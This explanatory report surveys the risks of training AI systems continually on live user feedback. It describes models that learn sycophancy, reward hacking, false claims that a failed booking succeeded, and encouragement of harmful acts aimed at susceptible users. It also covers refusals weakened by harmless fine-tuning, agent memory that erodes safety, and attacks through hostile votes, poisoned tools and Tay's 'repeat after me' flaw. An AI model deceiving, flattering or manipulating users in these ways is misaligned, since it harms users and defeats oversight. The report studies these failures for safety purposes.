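Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit flaws anywhere in the process of collecting and scoring data. But they also argue that it is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when they can't get their work done, so each attempted hack becomes "a bug report".

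Cursor's two examples only partly support this argument. Programmers who ran into broken tool calls probably were annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance couldn't lower the reward. The needless questions didn't lower the reward enough for training to eliminate them either. Cursor's staff caught them by tracking the rate of edits, which was separate from the reward. In both cases, training kept rewarding the bad behaviour until people found and fixed the flaw.

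Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture this. Their argument is strongest when users can see the cheating and object to it, and the company uses a record of their objection. If Composer wrote code that looked right and failed a month later, none of this would happen in time. Unlike a bug report from a simulation, one from live training reaches the company only after somebody's work has gone badly.

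### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users may also see the behaviour and like it, as with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can penalise a correct answer that contradicts the user.

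In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was strongly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

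Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

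The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published its explanation and said that launching had been "the wrong call".

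The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped train the model. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on those ratings.

This was a single update trained partly on user feedback, not continuous learning. It is still relevant because the ratings came from live users and OpenAI had an earlier version to compare it with and restore. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

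The episode also gives some support to Cursor's argument, because real use exposed within days what the earlier tests had missed. But by then the update had reached everyone. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, which misses harms that people notice only later.

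### What a heart or a thumbs-up measures

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran into similar problems at Meta when they trained on reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They used the heart that people can attach to a reply, which only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received. They trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies during training, to predict the chance of a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on this prediction, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed.

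In an A/B test, the smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. If the starting rate was near 0.1%, a 28% increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell with both weights, and helpfulness fell further with the larger one. Pushing too hard for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

The reward model predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and changes in the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But hearts were an unreliable measure of a good response, and predicting them more accurately wouldn't solve that. People often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, and they rarely gave one to a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

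Meta also runs a product in which people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind it and explain why they stopped short of training directly on thumbs-up:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a useful question, and gave it to the final answer instead. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore preferred long answers to questions. Composer had learned to ask too much, and this signal would have taught a model to ask too little.
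- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- The reward model also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

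Nie and colleagues used these signals only as extra scores when choosing which replies to train on. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, and it could also fail. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on internal conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released this version, the share of users who engaged with it barely changed, and those users engaged 2.9% less. The model had also started using far more emojis.

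The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. Later versions that stayed below that limit raised engagement again. But engagement is also a proxy for the user's interests, and a character could score well on it by keeping someone talking until three in the morning.

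### Manipulating a susceptible minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which a model treats most users well and harms only those who reward the harmful behavior. This would be harder to catch than flattery that reaches everyone, which is fairly easy to notice.

The researchers started with a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, they collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the model to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

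In one scenario, a simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them.

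Some users probably wouldn't reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The conversations included background about each user, so training could raise the reward from the susceptible 2% without lowering it from the rest. For the main version, the researchers had asked for backgrounds suggesting that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but they report that the result didn't require these hints.

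An A/B test based on ratings would probably count this harm as an improvement, because the susceptible users would rate the dangerous encouragement higher.

The researchers' safeguards worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter had more trouble recognising as harmful.

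These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find susceptible users, if such users exist and it has some way to recognise them, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They admit that one scenario, in which people who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience, was unrealistic.

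Later evidence from real users supports the general concern but does not yet show targeting. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts both suggest that training on people's reactions moves a model towards pleasing them. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from around the same time in which training on ratings from paid annotators led models to mislead the annotators about facts and code. But annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, while a deployed chatbot with a memory may have a great deal of information about its user.

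### When customers politely thank a failure

The booking scenario depended on an error that users couldn't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning for weeks from users who may be unable to see a failure or too polite to mention it. The preprint, dated November 2026, covers 127 simulated deployments, some a year long. In most, a small language model worked through 30 new tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted.

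The main experiments used a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy what a customer asked for. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests on 50 tasks that it never trained on. It started at about 13. Kongsilp compared these ways of choosing the lessons, with five runs each:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score after 14 days |
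|---|---|
| The true result of the purchase | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the user | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

A model that judged its own work averaged a score of 55 after a week, close to the 62 reached by training on true results, but its score fell by half in the second week. Kongsilp extended a version in which the model also received the user's reaction to a full year. By the end, its average had fallen to 5, while a model trained on true results scored 61. A company that tested only the first week would have missed the decline.

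Kongsilp then tried using a separate model only to read users' reactions. Its weights stayed frozen, so training the shopping model couldn't change how it scored reactions. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and sometimes they gave up politely. One asked for loafers and got nothing, but thanked the shopping model warmly before leaving. The separate model gave this reaction the highest possible score, with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson for the shopping model.

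Three of the five runs with this reader collapsed after the first night, meaning that the model nearly stopped buying things. Collapsed models made a purchase on 4% of test tasks, down from 19% before any training. Each had learned from between one and three polite reactions to failure, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

Across 97 of the two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Kongsilp notes that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only produce more failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that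 night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 runs ended below 28, and its model never learned from anything.

The next version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. If not, the model learned nothing from the reaction. On recorded reactions, this version mistook polite complaints and give-ups for success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of the five runs stayed close to the run trained on true results. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single case in which a user politely gave up. By day 60 the other four had also fallen, to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were genuine successes. They were getting only about two lessons a day, and Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

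Even a perfect reader can't recover information that the user never had. In another experiment, the model handled customer service requests, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the model had done what they asked. They thanked it sincerely, and the reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons the reader accepted came from failed tasks. An agent that fails 80% of its tasks would produce the same share if customers thanked it regardless of the result.

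After 30 days of training on customers' thanks, the larger of the two models in this experiment completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23% at the start. A model trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%, so the thanks may not explain the whole fall. With three runs of each, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance, and Kongsilp ran no version without learning for comparison. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, which both models practised. The model trained on true successes ended at 35%, and the one trained on customers' reactions ended at 2%.

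This is a single-author preprint about very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), and all the users were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shop's customers himself, and the model learned little there beyond completing a purchase. Some of the sudden collapses may also depend on scale, because each run had at most six lessons on its first night and one mistake could dominate the training. A single misleading reaction hardly matters in Cursor's batches of billions of tokens. But, as with modelling error in a simulation, more data won't correct a bias that most customers share, such as thanking the assistant for refunds that never arrive.

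Kongsilp suggests trusting a user's judgment only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. He also proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. The router company could wait to see whether the refund reached the customer's account before treating her thumbs-up as a lesson. But the assistant would learn later, and it might mislead other customers in the meantime.

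### Learning from what users write next

A thumbs-down shows the developer that something was wrong, while a message such as "I said YES or NO only" also shows what it was. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) presents a way to train on such messages without turning them into ratings.

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user then complains. The method shows the same model the original question together with the complaint, and calculates how likely it now is to produce each token of its original reply. For token i, the training signal is:

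Aᵢ = ln(probability with the follow-up message / probability without it)

For example, if the complaint lowers the probability of the unnecessary words from 50% to 5%, the signal is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes those words less likely in similar situations. If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the two probabilities are usually close, so the signal is near zero and the model learns little. A simpler system might count the change of subject as approval.

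The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen3-8B, on five standard tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard questions, mostly maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 |
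| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on the first test, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard questions. Gains for the other two models were mostly modest. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes, keeping about 3% of the originals. With a random sample instead, Qwen3-8B improved less on the first two tests and lost 0.6 points on hard questions.

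These results are good evidence that ordinary conversations contain useful corrections, but weaker evidence about the safety of learning in a live product. The conversations were old logs of people talking to other models, and nobody used the new models while they were learning. The researchers also tested repeated updates, using simulated users with fixed tastes in writing style. After 50 exchanges, the updated model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time, and when the researchers reversed a user's taste, the model adapted. But a simulated user who wants shorter answers can see at once whether an answer is short, so the test did not cover the problem that Kongsilp found in customer service.

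The method also needs the user to send another message after the assistant responds. Around 6,000 of the about 20,000 conversations in the filtered collection had no such message, so the researchers had to leave them out. Some of those users may have been satisfied, and others may have given up. The customer in the refund case has no reason to correct the assistant, because she believes it has helped her.

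Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages can also reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method can't by itself distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback when it reconsiders its reply. They haven't tested this, and Williams and colleagues' experience with filters suggests it could stop obvious abuses but miss subtler ones.

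## How can new learning damage a system that already worked?

Even when every lesson is correct, learning it can damage something the system already did well. Suppose a customer reports a flashing light. The router company's assistant calculates a score and recommends a restart if the score is positive or a firmware update if it is negative:

score = a + b × (1 if the router is old) + c × (1 if the router is new)

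In January a is 3, b is −1 and c is 0. Old routers score a + b = 2, so their owners are correctly told to restart them. New routers score a + c = 3, so their owners are also told to restart, but they need the firmware update. The company retrains the assistant on chats about new routers until those routers score −3. These chats involve a and c but not b, so training lowers a and c by 3 each. Old routers now score 0 − 1 = −1, and their owners get the wrong advice. The training data contained no mistakes, but it also contained no chats about old routers, so nothing in training counteracted the change to a, which both groups share.

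A language model has billions of weights instead of three, but its tasks share them in the same way. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al., 2025) groups the remedies into reusing old examples, restricting changes to important weights, and adding new parts to the model.

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. A *weight penalty* makes it costly to change weights that the old task depends on, by training the model to minimise:

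error on the new data + (λ/2) × [sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²]

Here Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the router example, both methods can fix the new advice without breaking the old:

| Training | a | b | c | Score, old routers | Score, new routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (January) | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 (wrong) |
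| New chats only | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1 (wrong) | −3 |
| New chats with replay | 1 | 1 | −4 | 2 | −3 |
| New chats, with a penalty strong enough to hold a at 3 | 3 | −1 | −6 | 2 | −3 |

Replay requires the company to keep old chats, which may be private or out of date. The penalty works here because c can still change. A strong penalty would prevent the assistant from learning the new advice if doing so required changing a.

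*Adapters* are small sets of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B that has 40 million trainable weights, 0.59% of the model. The company can remove an adapter to restore the old model. But while the adapter is on, it can change the answers for every customer, including owners of old routers.

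Forgetting remains common in language models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tool use, then finance, then biology. Only one of the eight methods it compared finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. That method, a form of *distillation*, trains the new version to keep its outputs close to the previous version's while it learns the new task. In the same study, distillation methods struggled to replace outdated facts, perhaps because staying close to the previous version also preserves its mistakes.

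Some apparent forgetting may be easier to repair than it seems. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer. For methods that used replay or distillation, this closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For plain sequential training, it closed about three quarters. Much of the old knowledge was therefore still in the model, but the output layer no longer used it properly. Users still get worse results until that layer is retrained, and retraining it requires examples of the old tasks.

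### Better on average, worse for some

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handled correctly and the updated version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy from 90 cases in 100 to 92, but five customers who used to get correct answers now get wrong ones. The update must also have fixed seven of the ten old mistakes, since 90 − 5 + 7 = 92.

The loss can be larger when people work with the system. Suppose a support worker has learned which ten cases the assistant gets wrong. She handles those herself, correctly, and passes on the other 90 answers without checking them, so together they get all 100 right. After the update, she still handles the same ten cases, including the seven the assistant would now get right, and passes on its five new mistakes. Together they now get 95 right, even though the assistant alone gets two more right than before.

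Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People repeatedly decided whether to rely on an AI system's recommendation, and learned from the results which cases it tended to get wrong. The researchers found that an update that made the system more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the system. Ordinary retraining also produced such errors on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. To reduce them, the researchers penalised new errors more heavily during training, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

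The experiment used a simple game, so it doesn't show how quickly professionals would adjust at work. But people need experience with a new version to adjust to it, and a system that changes every few hours may not give them enough time.

To find the flips, the company has to run both versions on the same saved cases, because comparing average results with a frozen group would show only the gain of two. It also has to allow for chance, since language models often give different answers to the same question. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time, two runs of the same version will show a "negative flip" 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Running the old version twice gives the company a baseline rate of flips.

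### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can undo this even if it contains nothing harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They then tested the models on 240 harmful requests. Averaged over the six possible task orders, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B.

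The effect of a task depended on what came before it. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% when it was trained on science questions first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A company that tested each kind of update separately on the original model could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a series of updates.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested replay and distillation as safeguards, using 500 extra examples. Most were harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Replay trained the model on these responses, while distillation trained it to match the original model's outputs on the same examples. The table gives averages over three of the task orders. The "harmless" requests were chosen to look suspicious, so the refusal rates would be much lower for ordinary customers.

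| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks, replay and distillation | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

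Training on the tasks alone made both models refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests. Replay made them refuse more than they had before training, and Mistral refused many requests it should have answered. Distillation kept each model's refusals close to their original level, which worked fairly well for Llama but left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar across methods, so a company that tested only task performance would have missed these differences.

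Other studies also find that harmless training can weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on school maths problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds that models that process speech can still detect harmful requests after harmless training, but refuse fewer of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that, similarly, harmless training of text models disrupts the mechanism that turns a model's internal state into a refusal. This would explain why safety is easy to lose but possible to recover.

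Operators have to test what a model does after every update, because checking the internal mechanism behind its refusals can be misleading. Earlier research found a single direction in a model's internal activity that largely controls refusals. But when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked this direction in Mistral, distillation preserved it almost perfectly and left the model answering 46.7% of harmful requests, while replay changed it considerably and cut the rate to 1.0%.

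### When one safeguard displaces another

Training meant to improve safety can also erase earlier safety training. Arif and colleagues tried to fix three faults in Llama-2-7B, one after another: toxic language, gender bias and answering harmful requests. They froze the model's weights and trained only a "patch", a block of numbers equivalent to 50 tokens that goes in front of every prompt.

On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxic rate was 100% without a patch and 43% with a patch trained only for toxicity. Training for all three faults in sequence, starting with toxicity, left the rate at 85%, so about three quarters of the first improvement (42 of 57 percentage points) was lost. For the last fault in the sequence, safe responses to harmful requests rose from 10% to 94%.

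Giving each fault its own patch didn't reliably solve the problem. In a separate test with two faults, putting a toxicity patch and a bias patch side by side kept the toxic rate at zero. But with three faults, stacking the patches gave a toxic rate of 93%. Averaging them gave 99% and left the model slightly less safe on harmful requests than it was with no patch. The result comes from one older model, and a larger patch might have had room for all three lessons. Still, it shows that freezing a model's weights doesn't prevent forgetting if new lessons have to share some other limited space.

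### Agents that change their own memory and tools

Many agents now keep notes on past tasks, write small programs for later use, or reorganise how they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes *misevolution* when they lead to unintended harm.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes, but only 54.4% with the notes in its prompt. The rate at which it successfully carried out harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

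Memory can also spread a bad lesson suddenly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this happens when an agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and looks up similar ones to guide later decisions. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed. One misleading reaction can affect how such an agent treats the next similar customer, without first having to influence a large training batch.

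The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which past success pointed towards the wrong action. In one, a medical agent's records favoured reassurance, but the new patient had been shot. Several leading models chose actions that harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memory, which is good evidence that the memory caused the harm. But the researchers deliberately chose misleading memories, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in normal use.

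When an agent writes its own tools, a program that was safe for one job may be unsafe for the next. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Across 25 test cases and eight models, creating and reusing tools led to unsafe behaviour 65.5% of the time on average. This figure is weaker evidence of harm from learning than the memory results, because an agent that wrote a new program for every job might also make many of these mistakes.

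Agents that adopt other people's tools can also import deliberate attacks. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of these copies. Explicitly telling that model to check for safety raised its rejection rate to 69.0%. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent's tool library may gradually lose its safety tools if tools are selected for completing tasks, and that tools that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination.

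A change that looks harmless can make a system less safe. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve how a group of agents wrote code. The resulting process made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. The refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favored detailed answers, and a complete harmful program is more detailed than a partial one.

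### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Users sometimes try to make a system misbehave, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, its website said the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

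In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for Tay's posts and wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a spokesperson blamed a "coordinated effort by some users".

Some of Tay's posts involved no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) says the company discovered that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me". A version that had the same function but couldn't learn would have posted the same messages, so the harm came from a flaw present at release. eWeek says Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own. Tay may have learned to write those, but a chatbot can also produce offensive text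 because of its original training data or the message it is answering. Lee's post doesn't separate these causes. Tay is therefore strong evidence that hostile users will attack a public chatbot within hours, but weaker evidence about how quickly they can teach it to produce offensive text.

### BlenderBot 3 and the problem of hostile feedback

Meta took more precautions with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could rate replies and explain what was wrong with them, and Meta planned to use this feedback to improve later versions. Within days people were sharing its offensive and false replies. The problems probably came from the released model or from web pages it had searched, so the replies, like Tay's, aren't evidence that users had taught the chatbot anything.

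Meta's researchers expected some users to give feedback in bad faith. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial and non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to learn from "helpers" while ignoring "trolls". Some methods judged each message separately, and others considered everything a user had contributed. Considering all of a user's contributions generally worked best, both on a purpose-built test and on conversations from a deployed chatbot, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, while a single suspicious rating could be an honest mistake.

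This defence is weaker against someone who behaves well most of the time or spreads the work over many accounts. It can also exclude sincere people with unusual views or needs, from whom the system may already have little feedback.

Newer work suggests that even one hostile user can damage a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that a user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies could change how a model answered other people after it was trained on those votes. The changed models repeated invented facts, wrote code with security flaws and spread fake financial news. These were controlled experiments, and a large company's filters or volume of honest feedback might have weakened the effect.

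Honest feedback may be scarcer than it seems, because few users rate anything. If customers rate 0.1% of a million messages, about the rate at which Meta AI's users gave hearts, the company has 1,000 ratings. Fifty hostile accounts could match that total with 20 ratings each. Counting only one rating per account would cut the hostile share to about 5% if the honest ratings all came from different people. But even a small share can matter if those ratings concern a subject that nobody else rates, such as a fake helpline number.

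On that subject, the router company can check any number in a proposed lesson against its own list, which is a better defence than guessing who is sincere. Few lessons are this easy to verify. If hostile users praise bad advice about a rare fault, the company may have no record to check it against, and the few honest customers with that fault may not have rated anything.

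## Which algorithms can bound the harm while learning is under way?

The router company can't check everything its system learns from users, but it can limit how much harm a bad update does before the company discovers it. Standard bandit algorithms don't limit this harm, but other algorithms do. Some of their guarantees cover every policy that users encounter, while others cover only the final policy.

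### A budget for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. A *conservative bandit* enforces this kind of limit by requiring, after every user t:

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The left side adds up the average results of the options users got. On the right, μ₀ is the baseline policy's average result, and α is the fraction of it the company is willing to lose.

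Suppose the baseline restores 80% of connections and α is 0.05, so the total must stay at or above 0.76 per customer. Each customer who gets the baseline adds 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 to the margin above that limit. New instructions might always fail, so trying them on one customer could reduce the margin by 0.76. Building up that much takes 19 baseline customers, so at most one customer in 20 (5%) can get the new instructions. If the company knows that they work at least 60% of the time, a trial reduces the margin by at most 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16. Four baseline customers make up for that, so up to 20% of customers can get the new instructions.

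Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies this to each user in turn:

1. It picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary UCB algorithm would.
2. It uses the results so far to calculate a lower limit on each option's success rate, and adds up the lowest total that past choices and this one could have produced.
3. If that total still meets the requirement, the user gets the option. Otherwise the user gets the baseline.

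The lower limits rise as good results come in, and the algorithm also recalculates the value of its earlier trials. An option that starts with 5% of traffic can therefore receive a growing share.

To see what this costs, suppose the new instructions really work for 90% of customers. The simplest lower limit that Wu and colleagues give is:

lower limit = success rate so far − √(2 ln(Ks³/δ) / s)

Here s is the number of times the system has tried the option, K is the number of new options and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With one new option, δ = 0.05 and results close to the true rate, the algorithm gives the baseline to about 2,000 of its first 2,750 customers and the new instructions to everyone after that. The delay causes about 200 extra failures, whether the company has ten thousand customers or ten million. If α is 0.01, about 14,000 customers get the baseline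 first, and the extra failures rise to about 1,400.

The guarantee holds throughout learning, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the total meets the requirement after every user. It also holds, with similar regret, if the algorithm has to learn the baseline's success rate. In the simulations, a rival algorithm had lower regret, but it was designed to meet the requirement only at the end and violated it in the early rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that meets the requirement has regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀).

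Setting α to zero would leave no budget for trying anything that might be worse than the baseline, but a positive α permits a lasting loss. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that the requirement alone allows regret to grow in proportion to αT. Among a million customers, the company could restore 40,000 fewer connections than the baseline without breaking its limit. Conservative UCB's separate bound on regret rules this out.

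A fixed cap on exploration gives cruder protection. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Explore-Exploit*, describe a framework that Facebook tested on live users. An example configuration explores on 10% of requests in English. If all other users get the usual service, even a useless option can't reduce the total reward by more than 10% on average. In one test, the framework took a few days to settle on a setting for a personalisation model that was meant to produce an 11% click rate. Liu and colleagues don't report how much users lost in the meantime.

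### Who the budget doesn't protect

Because the limit applies to a running total, the harm can be concentrated. After 10,000 customers on the baseline, the budget is 400, which covers 526 failures in a row. Those failures could all affect customers who own refurbished routers.

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses a stricter rule, which requires each action's expected result to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Until the algorithm has enough data, it explores by making small random changes to the baseline action. This could suit actions that can be adjusted slightly, such as a price or a dose, but not a choice between separate actions, such as a restart and a factory reset.

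Budgets are harder to calculate when users only compare options, as when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, because the choice doesn't show whether either answer is good. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) therefore score an answer by its probability of beating the best one available. The score of the better answer in each pair counts towards the total, which must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's. When the budget is too low, the algorithm continues to learn by showing the baseline's answer beside another chosen for how informative the comparison will be.

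In simulations with 10,000 comparisons and α = 0.05, an algorithm without the limit fell to 84% of the baseline's total and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 comparisons. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the algorithm without the limit. Always using the baseline produced 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. These figures are averages over 50 runs, so a bad run might not show up in them. Deb and colleagues also tuned the algorithms to settings their proof doesn't cover. The limit counts only the better answer in each comparison, so it doesn't protect a user who follows the worse one.

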